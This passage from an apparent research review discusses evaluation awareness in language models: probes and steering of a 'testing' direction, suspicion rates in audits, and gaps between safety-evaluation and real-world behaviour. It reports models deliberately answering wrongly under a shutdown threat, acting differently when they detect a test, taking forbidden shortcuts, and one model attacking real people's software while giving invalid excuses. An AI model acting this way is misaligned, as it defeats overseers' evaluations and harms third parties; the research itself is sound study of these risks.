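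Gemma 2 2B answered 77.0% correctly, while the probe's AUROC of 0.756 corresponds to an accuracy of about 69%. A low probe score therefore does not show that a model cannot recognise a test. The decline in probe scores across Gemma 2 could partly reflect a direction that fits the larger models poorly, although their answers also got worse.

Models' written responses are an equally incomplete guide. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, at least 93.9% of each model's responses to prompts from an honesty benchmark showed no sign of suspicion. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and the suspicion in the response was below 0.19 at every layer. Pushing activations towards the testing side still made models mention tests more often. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest average increase was about 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in the 32B version. The researchers tried different ranges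 of layers in the two models, so this is weak evidence that the direction has less influence in larger models.

A direction that affects what a model says about tests may not affect how it performs in them. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent and that it should answer wrongly, which lowered its accuracy on hazardous questions from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the testing direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence that said the model was now deployed recovered 83%. The model evidently responded to information about its situation, but not through this direction.

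### Suspicion in frontier models

In 2026, developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models often suspected they were being tested. But in scenarios that gave AI agents a chance to misbehave, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested.

Anthropic also looked for internal signs that its models suspected a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the forum user cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge rated how strongly the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to something the model did. The rating passed Anthropic's threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos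 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema points out that these figures do not measure how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI measured behaviour directly and found that all six models they studied did worse on safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Telling it the wrong aim shifted performance in the opposite direction from telling it the right one.

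A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hints at what the benchmark measures, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the aim of the test as well as to being tested. peralice calls the results very tentative.

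A model's stated suspicion may not match what it represents as true. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI security test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Researchers who use such reasoning to label training data for a probe might therefore label excuses as beliefs.

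None of these reports shows whether the internal signal is better organised in larger models. A model can say more often that it suspects a test because its training encourages it to discuss tests or because the tests are less realistic, without any change in the geometry of its representations. Anthropic's figures draw on internal evidence, but they count transcripts and do not measure how accurately a fixed probe separates tests from deployment, whether it transfers to new kinds of tests, or how many directions it needs. The reports also compare successive models that were trained differently, so a clearer signal in the newest one could not be attributed to size.
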